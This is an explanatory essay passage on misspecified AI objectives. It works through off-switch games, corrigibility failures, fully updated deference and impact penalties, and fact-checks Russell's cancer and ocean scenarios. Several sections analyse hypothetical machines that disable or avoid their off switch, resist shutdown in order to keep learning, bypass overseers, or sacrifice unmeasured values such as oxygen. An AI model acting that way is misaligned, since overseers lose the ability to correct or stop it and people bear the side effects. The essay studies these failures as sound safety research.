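The first tenth of the repair removes half a per cent of the oxygen, which is a worthwhile trade, but the last hundredth removes 14 per cent. People are best off at x = 1/√10, or about 0.32, where the benefit of a little more pH exactly equals the harm from the oxygen it removes. At x = 0.6, they are only as well off as if they had never built the machine, and any further repair leaves them worse off.

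None of this can be seen in the machine's own score, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. Early trials would not help much either, because someone who ran the machine at low power and measured everything, including the oxygen, would correctly report that it was doing good.

The weight of 3 understates the machine's harm, since people need oxygen far more than they need the old pH. For a weight of w, the value returns to its starting level at x = 2w/(1 + w²). With w = 300, this is about 0.007, so the machine does net harm after less than one per cent of the repair.

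The result depends on three assumptions, and the most important is that pH and oxygen share a limit. If the machine could restore the pH without using oxygen, x and y could both equal 1, for a value of 4. A machine that counted only x would still give no weight to oxygen, but using oxygen would not help it increase x.

The machine must also be powerful enough to go past the good range. One that could restore only half of the lost pH would produce a value of about 3.10, which is better than doing nothing. So an incomplete objective can serve people well for years and then fail when they install a better optimiser.

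Finally, there must be no stopping point before the harm begins. An instruction to restore a third of the lost pH would work almost perfectly here. Russell's request also has a stopping point, since the machine can finish once the pH is back to its old level (x = 1). Alexander blames open-ended goals for much of the trouble in his cancer story, but here a goal with a clear end is just as bad because that end comes after the harm begins.

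The theorem goes further than this small case, in which people can lose at most 2 because oxygen cannot fall below zero. It does not show how soon the harm begins, or that any real task meets its conditions. A theorem of this kind cannot show whether curing cancer requires machines to use up something else that people value, because that is a question about medicine.

### Freezing everything else, or checking often

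Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In one, the robot must keep every attribute omitted from its objective exactly at the starting level. If the objective also values the remaining attributes as people do, any gain in the robot's score is an equal gain for people.

In the ocean case, however, this remedy prevents the repair. The machine starts with all the oxygen, at y = 1, and the limit then allows only x = 0. It could do some good only if it had resources to spare. If it started at y = 0.9 and kept the oxygen there, it could raise x to 0.44 and the true value from 2.7 to 3.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that making a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalizing changes to the world in general, and have tested these penalties mostly in small simulated environments.

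The other remedy is for people to inspect the world at regular intervals, when they can give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may be wasteful, because it might destroy a huge amount of something people value for a tiny gain in its score. The only safe policy would then be to switch it off before it did anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only when this helps its objective. People can then include in each new objective the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, and for small enough changes a higher score means a better world.

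In the ocean case, the sensitivity of pH is 1/(2x) and that of oxygen is 3/(2y). When the machine has restored very little, pH has a much higher sensitivity than oxygen, so people are right to ask for more pH. The two sensitivities are equal at the best point, x = 0.32, and people should stop the machine there.

The overseers have to notice the harm in time. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to the time between inspections, but Russell's catalyst works extremely fast. If the machine went from x = 0 to x = 1 between one inspection and the next, the overseers would discover the loss of oxygen only after it had happened. They also need to know that oxygen is worth measuring, and if they knew that, they could have included it in the original objective.

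Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. At each inspection, people choose the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot keeps all the others unchanged. This method eventually reaches the best possible state, but it requires the assumptions of both remedies. People must also be able to change the objective while the robot is running, and a robot that optimises a fixed objective has a reason to stop them.

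### Assistance games and the off switch

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) compares people and machines to employers and employees. A machine's conflict with its user comes from an incomplete objective or from differences in what the two know, whereas an employee may have conflicting interests from the start.

Russell favours assistance games, in which nobody has to write a complete objective. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, which depends on preferences that the machine has to learn from what the person does. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced a version called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, "inverse" because the machine infers the rewards from the person's behaviour.

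In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this idea to ask when a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately, which includes disabling the switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is to release a new ocean catalyst. With probability 0.95 it repairs the sea safely and is worth 100, and with probability 0.05 it uses up the oxygen and is worth −10,000. An informed overseer knows which is true and will approve only a safe catalyst. The expected values are:

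- Release it at once: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−10,000) = −405
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask the overseer: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95

A machine that counted only pH would release the catalyst, because the pH recovers whether or not the catalyst does harm, but one that gave some probability to a terrible loss would ask the overseer first. It would have no reason to disable the switch, since the overseer presses it only when the catalyst would do harm.

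Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let Δ be the advantage of asking over the best alternative. If the person always makes the right choice, then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

One term is the expected benefit of good actions that the person allows, and the other is the expected damage from bad actions that the person prevents. Neither can be negative. If the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and asking is better than any alternative. For the catalyst, the terms are 95 and 500, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is 95.

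The result still holds when the machine is quite confident, but its incentive to ask shrinks. If the chance of disaster is one in 100,000, releasing the catalyst is worth about 99.9 and asking is worth about 100. That difference of 0.1 justifies asking only if asking has almost no downside. By Russell's figure for cancer deaths, nearly 25,000 people would die while a machine waited a day for an answer about a cancer cure, so a machine sure enough of its cure might reasonably decide not to wait.

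The overseer must also be reasonably competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a large red off switch. If the overseer of the catalyst makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the catalyst is safe or not, asking is worth 95 − 595e. Once e exceeds about 16 per cent, the machine does better by doing nothing than by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a person whose mistakes follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of mistakes and any beliefs the machine might have, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

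Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a machine as uncertain as possible makes it less useful. In their simulations, the machine produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that the theorem assumes too much about how machines reason. The theorem resembles the statistician I. J. Good's result that free information never makes an ideal reasoner foreseeably worse off. This holds only if the reasoner maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it might be misled. Designers might want such caution in a machine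 that handles dangerous catalysts. Correct updating also takes so much computation that real machines can at best approximate it, and Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly makes refusing to learn the best choice in some situations.

Neth's other objection is that a machine may misunderstand the answer. He adapts Russell's example of a robot called Rob that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But if Rob mishears "yes" as "no" and "no" as "yes" more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, booking without asking is the better choice.

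### When the machine has ruled out the danger

In the catalyst case, the machine asks because it assigns a 5 per cent probability to the loss of oxygen. If it assigned that loss zero probability, perhaps because its designers left the reaction out of its model of chemistry, it would expect 100 from releasing the catalyst and 100 from asking. The theorem would still hold, but only in the weak sense that asking is no worse. If the overseer might be slow or refuse by mistake, the machine would prefer to release the catalyst, even though the true expected value of doing so would still be −405.

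An objection from the overseer would not correct the machine. Updating by the rules of probability cannot raise a probability of zero, whatever the evidence, so the machine has to treat the objection as an error. The same thing happens if it models the chemistry correctly but assigns zero probability to people caring about oxygen. In both cases, the omission is now in the machine's beliefs instead of its objective, and it is no easier for the designers to notice.

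Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an ordinary programming error can make a machine disregard a person's advice. The machine must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one case out of ten, someone has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the machine calculates the value as 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person advises.

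In 5 per cent of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, which causes an average loss of 2.5. No case produces a gain of more than 2, so no advice from the person can make the machine worth running. An off switch does not help, since the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

Carey then tries a machine with a fixed rule that makes it shut down on command. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores the recommendation, which brings the expected value to 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works, the faulty version does so and the losses return. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it, for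 instance because the machine can use the switch's hardware for something else.

He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small, separate from the rest of the program and simple enough for people to verify, so that it works even when the designers have made serious mistakes elsewhere. He thinks such a mechanism is compatible with assistance games. This seems right as a criticism of relying on the off-switch theorem alone. People want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, but the theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs about what people might want are sound.

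### When the overseer knows less than the machine

The catalyst case also relied on an informed overseer. If the overseer has never heard of the oxygen problem and approves every catalyst that restores pH, asking is worth −405, the same as releasing the catalyst without permission. A machine that knew of the risk should do nothing or tell the overseer about it. If the machine did not know of the risk either, asking would not protect against it.

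Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when each side knows something that the other does not. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

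| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because legacy code does little damage on the wrong version and the person now knows that any question is about modern code. So the best policy sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant aims only to help.

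This harms nobody in the example, since the person gains on average. The danger is that someone who sees an assistant bypass the switch cannot easily tell whether it is helping or has the kind of fault Carey describes.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks every time if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the full number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a few messages first can also make it ask less often. If it can communicate everything it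 has observed, it can again defer every time without loss.

These results apply uncomfortably well to the oxygen example, because Russell's machine presumably understands its catalyst much better than any overseer does. The overseer's only remaining advantage is knowing better what people want, which the machine is also supposed to be learning.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit a related limitation in their game, where the machine can learn about the person's preferences only from whether the person presses the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and decide for itself. In the catalyst case, asking an overseer who is wrong 5 per cent of the time is worth about 65. If the machine instead avoided shutdown and studied people and chemistry until it was certain of the answer, the result would be worth 95, assuming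 the study had no drawbacks.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Its example is a machine that gives a probability of one third to each of three accounts of what people value. The machine has begun to act on one of them when it sees its programmers moving towards the off switch. It infers that this account is wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of one half. If a compromise between those two would score 40 whichever is right, and people left to themselves would score 60 because they know which is right, the machine should let them turn it off.

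But the machine can also stay on, find out which account is right and then act on it. If that would score 90, it should resist shutdown even before it has learned anything, because the prospect of learning is reason enough to keep running.

Arbital argues that if designers made the machine believe it could never learn people's values by watching them, it would have no reason to defer to them. The machine defers only if it thinks that people act on values it does not know, and if they do, it can learn something about those values from their behaviour.

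Defenders of assistance games reply that the objection relies on an impossible standard, because any rational learner that kept being corrected would eventually conclude that it understood what people want. They add that a machine that really had learned this would do at least as well without correction as with it, so nobody would lose anything when it stopped deferring.

The reply is sound if the machine learns the right values. If it doesn't, it behaves like a machine that had the wrong fixed objective from the start. Alexander makes the point with a joke in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on his newsletter Astral Codex Ten. In the joke, an AI's makers announce that they have built it to satisfy human preferences instead of its own, and the AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Watching people could resolve its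 uncertainty about the colour, but would never lead it to question the paperclips.

Even a machine that considers the right possibilities may be unable to tell them apart. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines machines that infer a person's goal from her actions, and proves that this inference is limited when every action that is best for her true goal is also best for another goal. Suppose a machine watches a woman restore the pH of a bay with crushed rock. If she cares about oxygen as well as pH, the rock is her only good option, but if she cares only about pH, the rock and the catalyst are equally good. If the machine initially considered these two goals equally likely, it should now assign a probability of two thirds to her caring about oxygen. That one choice cannot justify a higher probability, even if she never makes mistakes.

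The paper also studies a solution in which the person chooses her actions partly to teach the machine, and the machine interprets them with that in mind. Under some conditions, this produces the best joint strategy for the whole game. For example, the woman could pay extra for a method that makes sense only if oxygen matters, but she would have to know that the machine was unsure about oxygen.

Arbital suggests that the machine would need some way to believe that its reasoning about human values will go wrong, even after taking that warning into account. According to its article, no known formal proposal for learning human values had withstood criticism as of 2017. Carey's separate shutdown mechanism is attractive because it could work even if the machine had learned the wrong values, though the machine would still need a reason to leave the mechanism in place.

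## Whether medicine and ocean chemistry allow the scenarios

The theorem about omitted variables is relevant to these stories only if ending cancer or repairing the sea requires a machine to sacrifice something else people value. A factual error in the stories undermines the argument if correcting it removes the need for that sacrifice. Some errors weaken only the illustration, because a different weapon or number could be substituted without changing the point.

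### Deaths that look like cures

Alexander's missiles would end cancer only if they killed everyone, which they probably wouldn't. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Up to three billion people would survive and could still get cancer, and fallout would cause it in some of them. A deadlier weapon would fix the example without changing Alexander's argument.

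His machine also uses a measure that cancer researchers would not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, usually prefers *overall survival*. The reference page *Overall Survival (OS)* quotes FDA guidance that defines this as the time from randomisation, when researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, until death from any cause. The measure covers every assigned patient, including those who never took the treatment, so it resembles the repaired instruction that refers to every person alive at the start. A death from a missile counts the same as a death from a tumour, so killing everyone on the first day would give the worst possible result.

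A measure that counts only cancer deaths can make the same massacre look like a success. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* explains that competing risks are events that prevent the event under study from happening. For example, a patient who dies in a car crash can no longer die of cancer.

Suppose cancer would kill 300 of 1,000 patients during a trial. A poison kills 500 of them on the first day, and cancer then kills 150 of the other 500. Cancer deaths have fallen from 30 to 15 per cent of patients, but total deaths have risen from 30 to 65 per cent. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns against mistaking such a fall for a benefit, since patients can "survive" one kind of event because another kind happened to them first.

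The same issue arises in ordinary cancer statistics. *Competing risks and cancer-specific mortality* (Tan, Eguchi and Adusumilli, 2017) discusses patients aged 75 or over who had surgery for early lung cancer. For up to two years after the operation, more of them died of other causes than of lung cancer.

Treatments can also shrink tumours while shortening lives. In 2022 the FDA withdrew its approval of the lymphoma drug umbralisib. In a trial, leukaemia patients who took it with another drug had gone longer before their disease got worse, but there was a possible increase in deaths. In August 2025 the agency proposed that every randomised cancer trial assess overall survival to detect harm from treatment, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

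So an oncologist would be unlikely to write the instruction in Alexander's story. That weakens the illustration, but his argument still holds because overall survival also has loopholes as a measure. A patient in a permanent coma counts as alive. A trial also compares two groups, so a machine that had to show the largest possible benefit could kill the patients not receiving its drug.

### Whether a cure needs more patients

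Russell's machine needs patients for its trials, and AI companies' promises about cancer have made it a practical question whether human testing limits progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told investors that cancer would be among the "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible.

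Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) that the main obstacles to curing cancer are poor data, the complexity of biology and badly designed incentives, not a shortage of intelligence. She adds that medical knowledge has grown enormously while annual drug approvals have stayed flat for decades. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the growing number of papers is a poor measure of intelligence. Approvals have also risen, from 18 new drugs in 2007 to 55 in 2023 at the FDA's main drug centre.

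Her point about human testing is stronger. She said that more than 90 per cent of treatments that work in mice fail to help people. She also told a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on technology's social effects, that "we can't scale the number of patients in a clinical trial." Russell's machine gets around that limit by giving more people cancer.

A trial that measures survival has to wait for deaths. A standard formula gives the number it needs:

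d = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate with the new treatment divided by the rate without it. The constants give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that does not exist. By this formula, 300 deaths are enough to detect a drug that lowers the death rate by about 28 per cent. If N patients start the trial and die at a constant rate λ, the wait is

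t = −ln(1 − d/N) / λ

The times below are arithmetic for 300 deaths, with a rate of 0.1 deaths per person per year, or roughly 10 per cent.

| Participants | Time until 300 deaths |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 years |
| 10,000 | 3.7 months |
| 100,000 | 11 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 days |

Using more patients would therefore save a lot of time. Russell's machine has millions of compounds to test, and if it divided eight billion people among only one million compounds, each would be tested on 8,000 people. By the same arithmetic, 300 deaths would take four to five months. Giving each person several tumours would allow more tests, but would make it hard to tell which tumour or compound had caused a death.

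The machine might not need to make anyone ill if it first narrowed its list of compounds. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that about 54 million people were alive in 2022 within five years of a cancer diagnosis. Testing a million compounds would leave only 54 people for each, but testing a thousand would leave 54,000, and a group that size would have 300 deaths in about three weeks. OncoDaily's *Cancer Trials Are Everywhere, So Why Can’t Patients Get In?* cites an advocacy group's figure that only 3 to 5 per cent of eligible patients take part in trials, so a machine that needed patients quickly could start by enrolling the rest.

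### What more patients cannot hurry

Some people doubt that human testing will remain a bottleneck. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a forum post about slowing AI, suggests that advanced AI might find extremely reliable ways to verify treatments without the usual human trials. Another commenter, in a discussion of *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, imagines a machine that runs the equivalent of decades of trials by simulating biology from first principles. If either is right, Russell's machine would not need to give people tumours to test treatments.

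Javorsky thinks such a simulation is infeasible because biology has no complete set of rules. She claims that computer chips covering the whole Earth could not simulate a minute of one person's biology. That may be true of a simulation that follows every molecule, but a useful prediction might need much less detail. In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with much of her essay but thinks she understates how much the algorithms need to improve. Someone who accepts his criticism can still think that trials take too long.

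Amodei has speculated that trials of better drugs could take a year. Ruxandra Teslo, who works on trial policy, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. A better drug is more likely to succeed, but doctors still have to recruit patients and follow them until something measurable happens. For example, drugs for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, have a success rate of 83.7 per cent in late trials, but those trials still need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years because fractures are rare.

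Teslo's two variables are less independent than this suggests. By the formula above, a trial of a drug that halved the death rate would need only about 65 deaths to show that the drug works, and a trial with 1,000 patients would reach that number in under a year. Amodei's figure is therefore possible for a very effective drug against a disease that kills quickly, if recruitment takes no time.

But proving a cure is harder than proving that a drug delays death. Hongchao Pan and colleagues (2017) studied women with a common type of breast cancer who were free of disease after five years of hormone treatment. Over the next 15 years, the cancer returned in distant parts of the body in 13 to 41 per cent of them, depending on how advanced it had been at diagnosis. Even giving breast cancer to a billion women would therefore not show within a month how many would relapse in the fifteenth year.

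The one-day trial in the table has a similar problem because it assumes a constant death rate. People with new tumours would not immediately start dying at 10 per cent a year, and a drug might need months to work. The machine could use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour size that predicts survival, but it would need long trials to learn which measurements predict a permanent cure.

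Induced tumours may also be poor substitutes for natural ones. Javorsky describes cancer as a disease that develops along with the patient's immune system and blood supply, often over decades, and that varies within a single tumour. A tumour that a machine grows in weeks would lack most of that history, so a drug that destroyed it might fail against natural cancers, just as drugs that cure cancer in mice usually fail in people.

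These facts weaken Russell's assertion that forced trials are the fastest way to find a cure. They weaken his argument less, because the trials would still provide some information sooner, and a machine that gave no weight to consent would have no reason to forgo that information.

### Southam's cancer injections

Doctors have deliberately injected people with cancer cells. In 1954 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, began injecting live cancer cells under the skin of patients with advanced cancer to learn how the body defends itself against the disease. Two years later he advertised for 25 volunteers at the Ohio State Penitentiary, and about 150 prisoners came forward. Rebecca Skloot reports in *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* (2010) that he injected more than 600 people in total, about half of them cancer patients.

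The healthy prisoners' immune systems destroyed the cells within weeks. Patients with advanced cancer took longer. In some of these patients the growths came back after doctors cut them out, and in one the cells spread to the lymph nodes.

A machine therefore could not give everyone tumours just by injecting them with somebody else's cancer. It would have to suppress their immune systems or alter their own cells. Suppressing immunity would ruin any test of a treatment that depends on it.

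In July 1963 Southam's team injected cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. All were seriously ill, and most did not have cancer. The doctors told them that the injection would test their resistance to disease, but not that it contained cancer cells. Southam believed that the cells were harmless to these patients and that the word "cancer" would frighten them needlessly.

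The hospital's research committee had not considered the experiment. Three young doctors refused to take part and later resigned, and a member of the hospital's board went to court to see the records. New York's Board of Regents found Southam and the hospital's medical director guilty of fraud, deceit and unprofessional conduct. It suspended their licences for a year, but then changed the penalty to probation. In 1966 the US Public Health Service began requiring committees to review the human research it funded, partly because of this case.

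A rule requiring informed consent would have stopped the Brooklyn injections. It might not have stopped the Ohio ones, because those prisoners knew about the cancer cells and had volunteered. People may not be able to consent freely in prison, but federal rules did not restrict research on prisoners until 1978.

### Losing a quarter of the oxygen

In Russell's ocean story, the machine uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen and humanity asphyxiates. Breathing depends on oxygen's partial pressure, which is its share of the total air pressure. Losing a quarter of the oxygen would reduce this at sea level from about 21 kilopascals to about 16, the same as in today's air at 2,400 metres. Millions of people live in Addis Ababa, which is at about that height, and millions more in Bogotá, which is higher.

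People at sea level would get out of breath more easily, and some would have headaches and sleep poorly until they adapted. Those with serious heart or lung disease could die. The danger would be worst in the mountains, where about 80 million people live above 2,500 metres. Bogotá would have as little oxygen as places at 4,800 metres have now, and La Paz as little as places at about 5,800 metres, which is higher than any permanent town.

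Fires would also burn less well, because oxygen would make up 16.6 per cent of the air instead of 21. Some archives prevent fires by keeping oxygen only slightly below that level. Millions might die, but most people would not suffocate. Losing half the oxygen would make breathing at sea level like breathing at 5,500 metres, roughly the limit for permanent settlement, and losing two thirds would make it like breathing at the summit of Everest.

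Russell could fix this error by changing "a quarter" to "two thirds", so it affects only the illustration, but the chemistry is a more serious problem.

### The missing reaction

The atmosphere contains about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles of oxygen (a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules or atoms), and Russell's reaction uses a quarter of it, about 9 × 10¹⁸ moles. The ocean has absorbed roughly 185 billion tonnes of carbon from human activity, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ moles. The reaction therefore uses about 600 molecules of oxygen for every carbon atom whose effect it has to undo.

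Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic because it forms carbonic acid. Undoing this takes roughly one unit of *alkalinity*, the capacity to neutralise acid, for each extra carbon atom. Oxygen can supply alkalinity if something gives it electrons:

O₂ + 2H₂O + 4e⁻ → 4OH⁻

Hydroxide neutralises acid. One molecule of oxygen produces four hydroxide ions, so repairing the oceans would use about 0.01 per cent of the atmosphere's oxygen, too little for anyone to notice.

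The difficult part is finding a source of electrons, since Russell's catalyst would supply neither reactants nor energy. The table shows what happens when oxygen reacts with some likely sources.

| Reaction | Effect on the sea | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Burning plant matter: CH₂O + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O | More acidic | Plants |
| Oxidising nitrogen: 2N₂ + 5O₂ + 2H₂O → 4H⁺ + 4NO₃⁻ | More acidic | A catalyst that nobody has found |
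| Rusting iron: 4Fe + 3O₂ + 6H₂O → 4Fe(OH)₃ | Almost no change | Metallic iron |
| Corroding magnesium: 2Mg + O₂ + 2H₂O → 2Mg²⁺ + 4OH⁻ | Less acidic | Metallic magnesium |

Magnesium would work, but factories have to make the metal, which takes a lot of energy. To consume a quarter of the oxygen, the machine would need about 450 trillion tonnes, while the world produces roughly a million tonnes a year. The reaction would also release more than ten times the alkalinity the ocean now contains. That would make the sea far too alkaline, and the machine would miss its target.

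A reaction with nitrogen seems to fit Russell's description best, because air and seawater already contain all the ingredients. Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall pointed out in a 1923 textbook that only the lack of a catalyst prevents much of the air from turning the oceans into dilute nitric acid. But this reaction would do the opposite of what the people in the story asked for. By calculation, using up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen this way would produce over twice as much acid as the ocean's alkalinity could neutralise. If rocks and sediment absorbed none of it, the sea would have a pH of about 2.5, close to that of vinegar.

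The worked ocean case assumed that restoring the pH uses up oxygen, but on these figures it uses very little. This error weakens the oxygen example, because a machine that considered only pH would have no reason to deplete the oxygen in the air. Some real proposals for the ocean come closer to the trade-off that the theorem requires.

### Repairs that people have tried

The most direct remedy for ocean acidification is to add something alkaline to the water. Rebecca Albright and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had run sodium hydroxide over part of the Great Barrier Reef to bring the water closer to its pre-industrial chemistry. The reef built its skeleton about 7 per cent faster.

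In 2025 the oceanographer Adam Subhas and his colleagues pumped about 16,200 gallons of sodium hydroxide into the Gulf of Maine, with a red dye to track it (Saving Seafood, 2026). They had a research permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency. If the solution was half sodium hydroxide by weight, undoing the whole ocean's acidification would take about 13 billion such releases. This calculation ignores the carbon dioxide that the treated water would then absorb.

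Electricity or crushed basalt can make seawater less acidic. Neither method consumes oxygen, but both have other side effects. In *Climate Engineering Would Alter the Oceans, Reshaping Marine Life*, Roberts, Visioni and colleagues reviewed eight kinds of climate intervention and found the lowest direct risk to the sea in an electrical method that splits salt water into an alkaline stream and an acidic one. Somebody then has to neutralise the acid or dispose of it safely. An AI that measured only the pH of the sea might pour it into rivers or groundwater. Crushed basalt produces no acid but releases iron and silicate, which favour some kinds of plankton over others.

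Iron fertilisation risks depleting oxygen in the water, though not in the air. Iron makes algae grow, and the algae take up carbon dioxide. When the algae die and sink, the bacteria that break them down consume oxygen. In 1991, Jorge Sarmiento and James Orr used a computer model of the Southern Ocean to predict that large-scale fertilisation could leave part of the deep Indian Ocean without oxygen.

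The ocean's oxygen is much easier to deplete than the atmosphere's because there is about 160 times less of it. Decay uses about 1.4 molecules of oxygen per carbon atom. If algae carried down as much carbon as the ocean has absorbed from human activity, and all of it decayed there, it would use up nearly 10 per cent of the ocean's dissolved oxygen. The same amount of oxygen is 0.06 per cent of what the atmosphere holds. By comparison, warming and pollution reduced the ocean's oxygen by about 2 per cent between 1960 and 2010.

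Fertilisation may not even correct the acidity, because algae release their carbon dioxide again when they decay. Roberts and colleagues explain that the effect depends on where the algae grow and where they decompose. Surface measurements alone could show an improvement while the deep water became more acidic.

In 2012 a company working with the village of Old Massett, on the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific to feed plankton and so bring back the salmon. The villagers had voted to lend the project 2.5 million Canadian dollars. In 2008, parties to the international treaties on dumping at sea had agreed that ocean fertilisation should go ahead only as legitimate scientific research, after an assessment. The agreement was not binding, and most of the world learned of the release months later from the press. The people who paid for the project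 had consented to it, but Roberts and colleagues warn that fertilising one area can deprive fisheries thousands of miles away of nutrients.

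## Experiments with penalties on side effects

Some researchers have tried to protect things like the oxygen in Russell's story without listing each one, by discouraging a machine from changing anything its task does not require. They usually use an *impact penalty*, which lowers the machine's score the more it changes its surroundings.

### Reward minus a weighted distance

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the machine's score at each step as

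r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state that the penalty compares with s. The function d measures the distance between the two states, and the weight β sets how much that distance matters.

In one example, a robot's shortest route across a room goes through a vase. In another, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the short cut is worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50, and each broken object counts as a distance of 1. With a penalty weight of β = 5, the first robot walks around the vase, because breaking it would lose 5 points to gain 1. The second robot still breaks three eggs, because it loses 15 points to gain 50. A flat ban on irreversible changes would also protect the vase, but it would prevent the second robot from making the omelette.

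### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when someone switched the machine on. But the world also changes by itself, so the machine loses points for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this *interference*. A machine penalized for changes to the world's hospitals since its first day would similarly have a reason to stop doctors from treating patients.

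The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. This baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent something. In another simulation, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. Since the vase breaks in the baseline world, the agent loses points at every step while the real vase is intact. It therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. This is called *offsetting*, in which a system undoes its own good effects to return to the baseline.

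Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019) to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, given everything the agent has already done. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline can miss delayed harm. An agent that puts a vase on the belt is not penalized, because the vase has not broken yet, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing further. To catch such harm, the agent has to compare two simulated futures, one starting from the state its action produces and one from the state that doing nothing would have produced. Even then, doing nothing is sometimes a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing.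 An agent driving the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too.

### Measuring the distance

One simple way to measure distance from the baseline is by how hard it would be to get back. Let R(x; y) be the *reachability* of state y from state x. It equals 1 if the states are the same, falls as the path from x to y gets longer, and is 0 if there is no path. The distance from the current state s to the baseline state s′ is then 1 − R(s; s′). But any irreversible act receives the maximum penalty of 1, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. If a task requires an irreversible act, such as breaking an egg, the agent gets no additional penalty for further damage, such as a kitchen fire.

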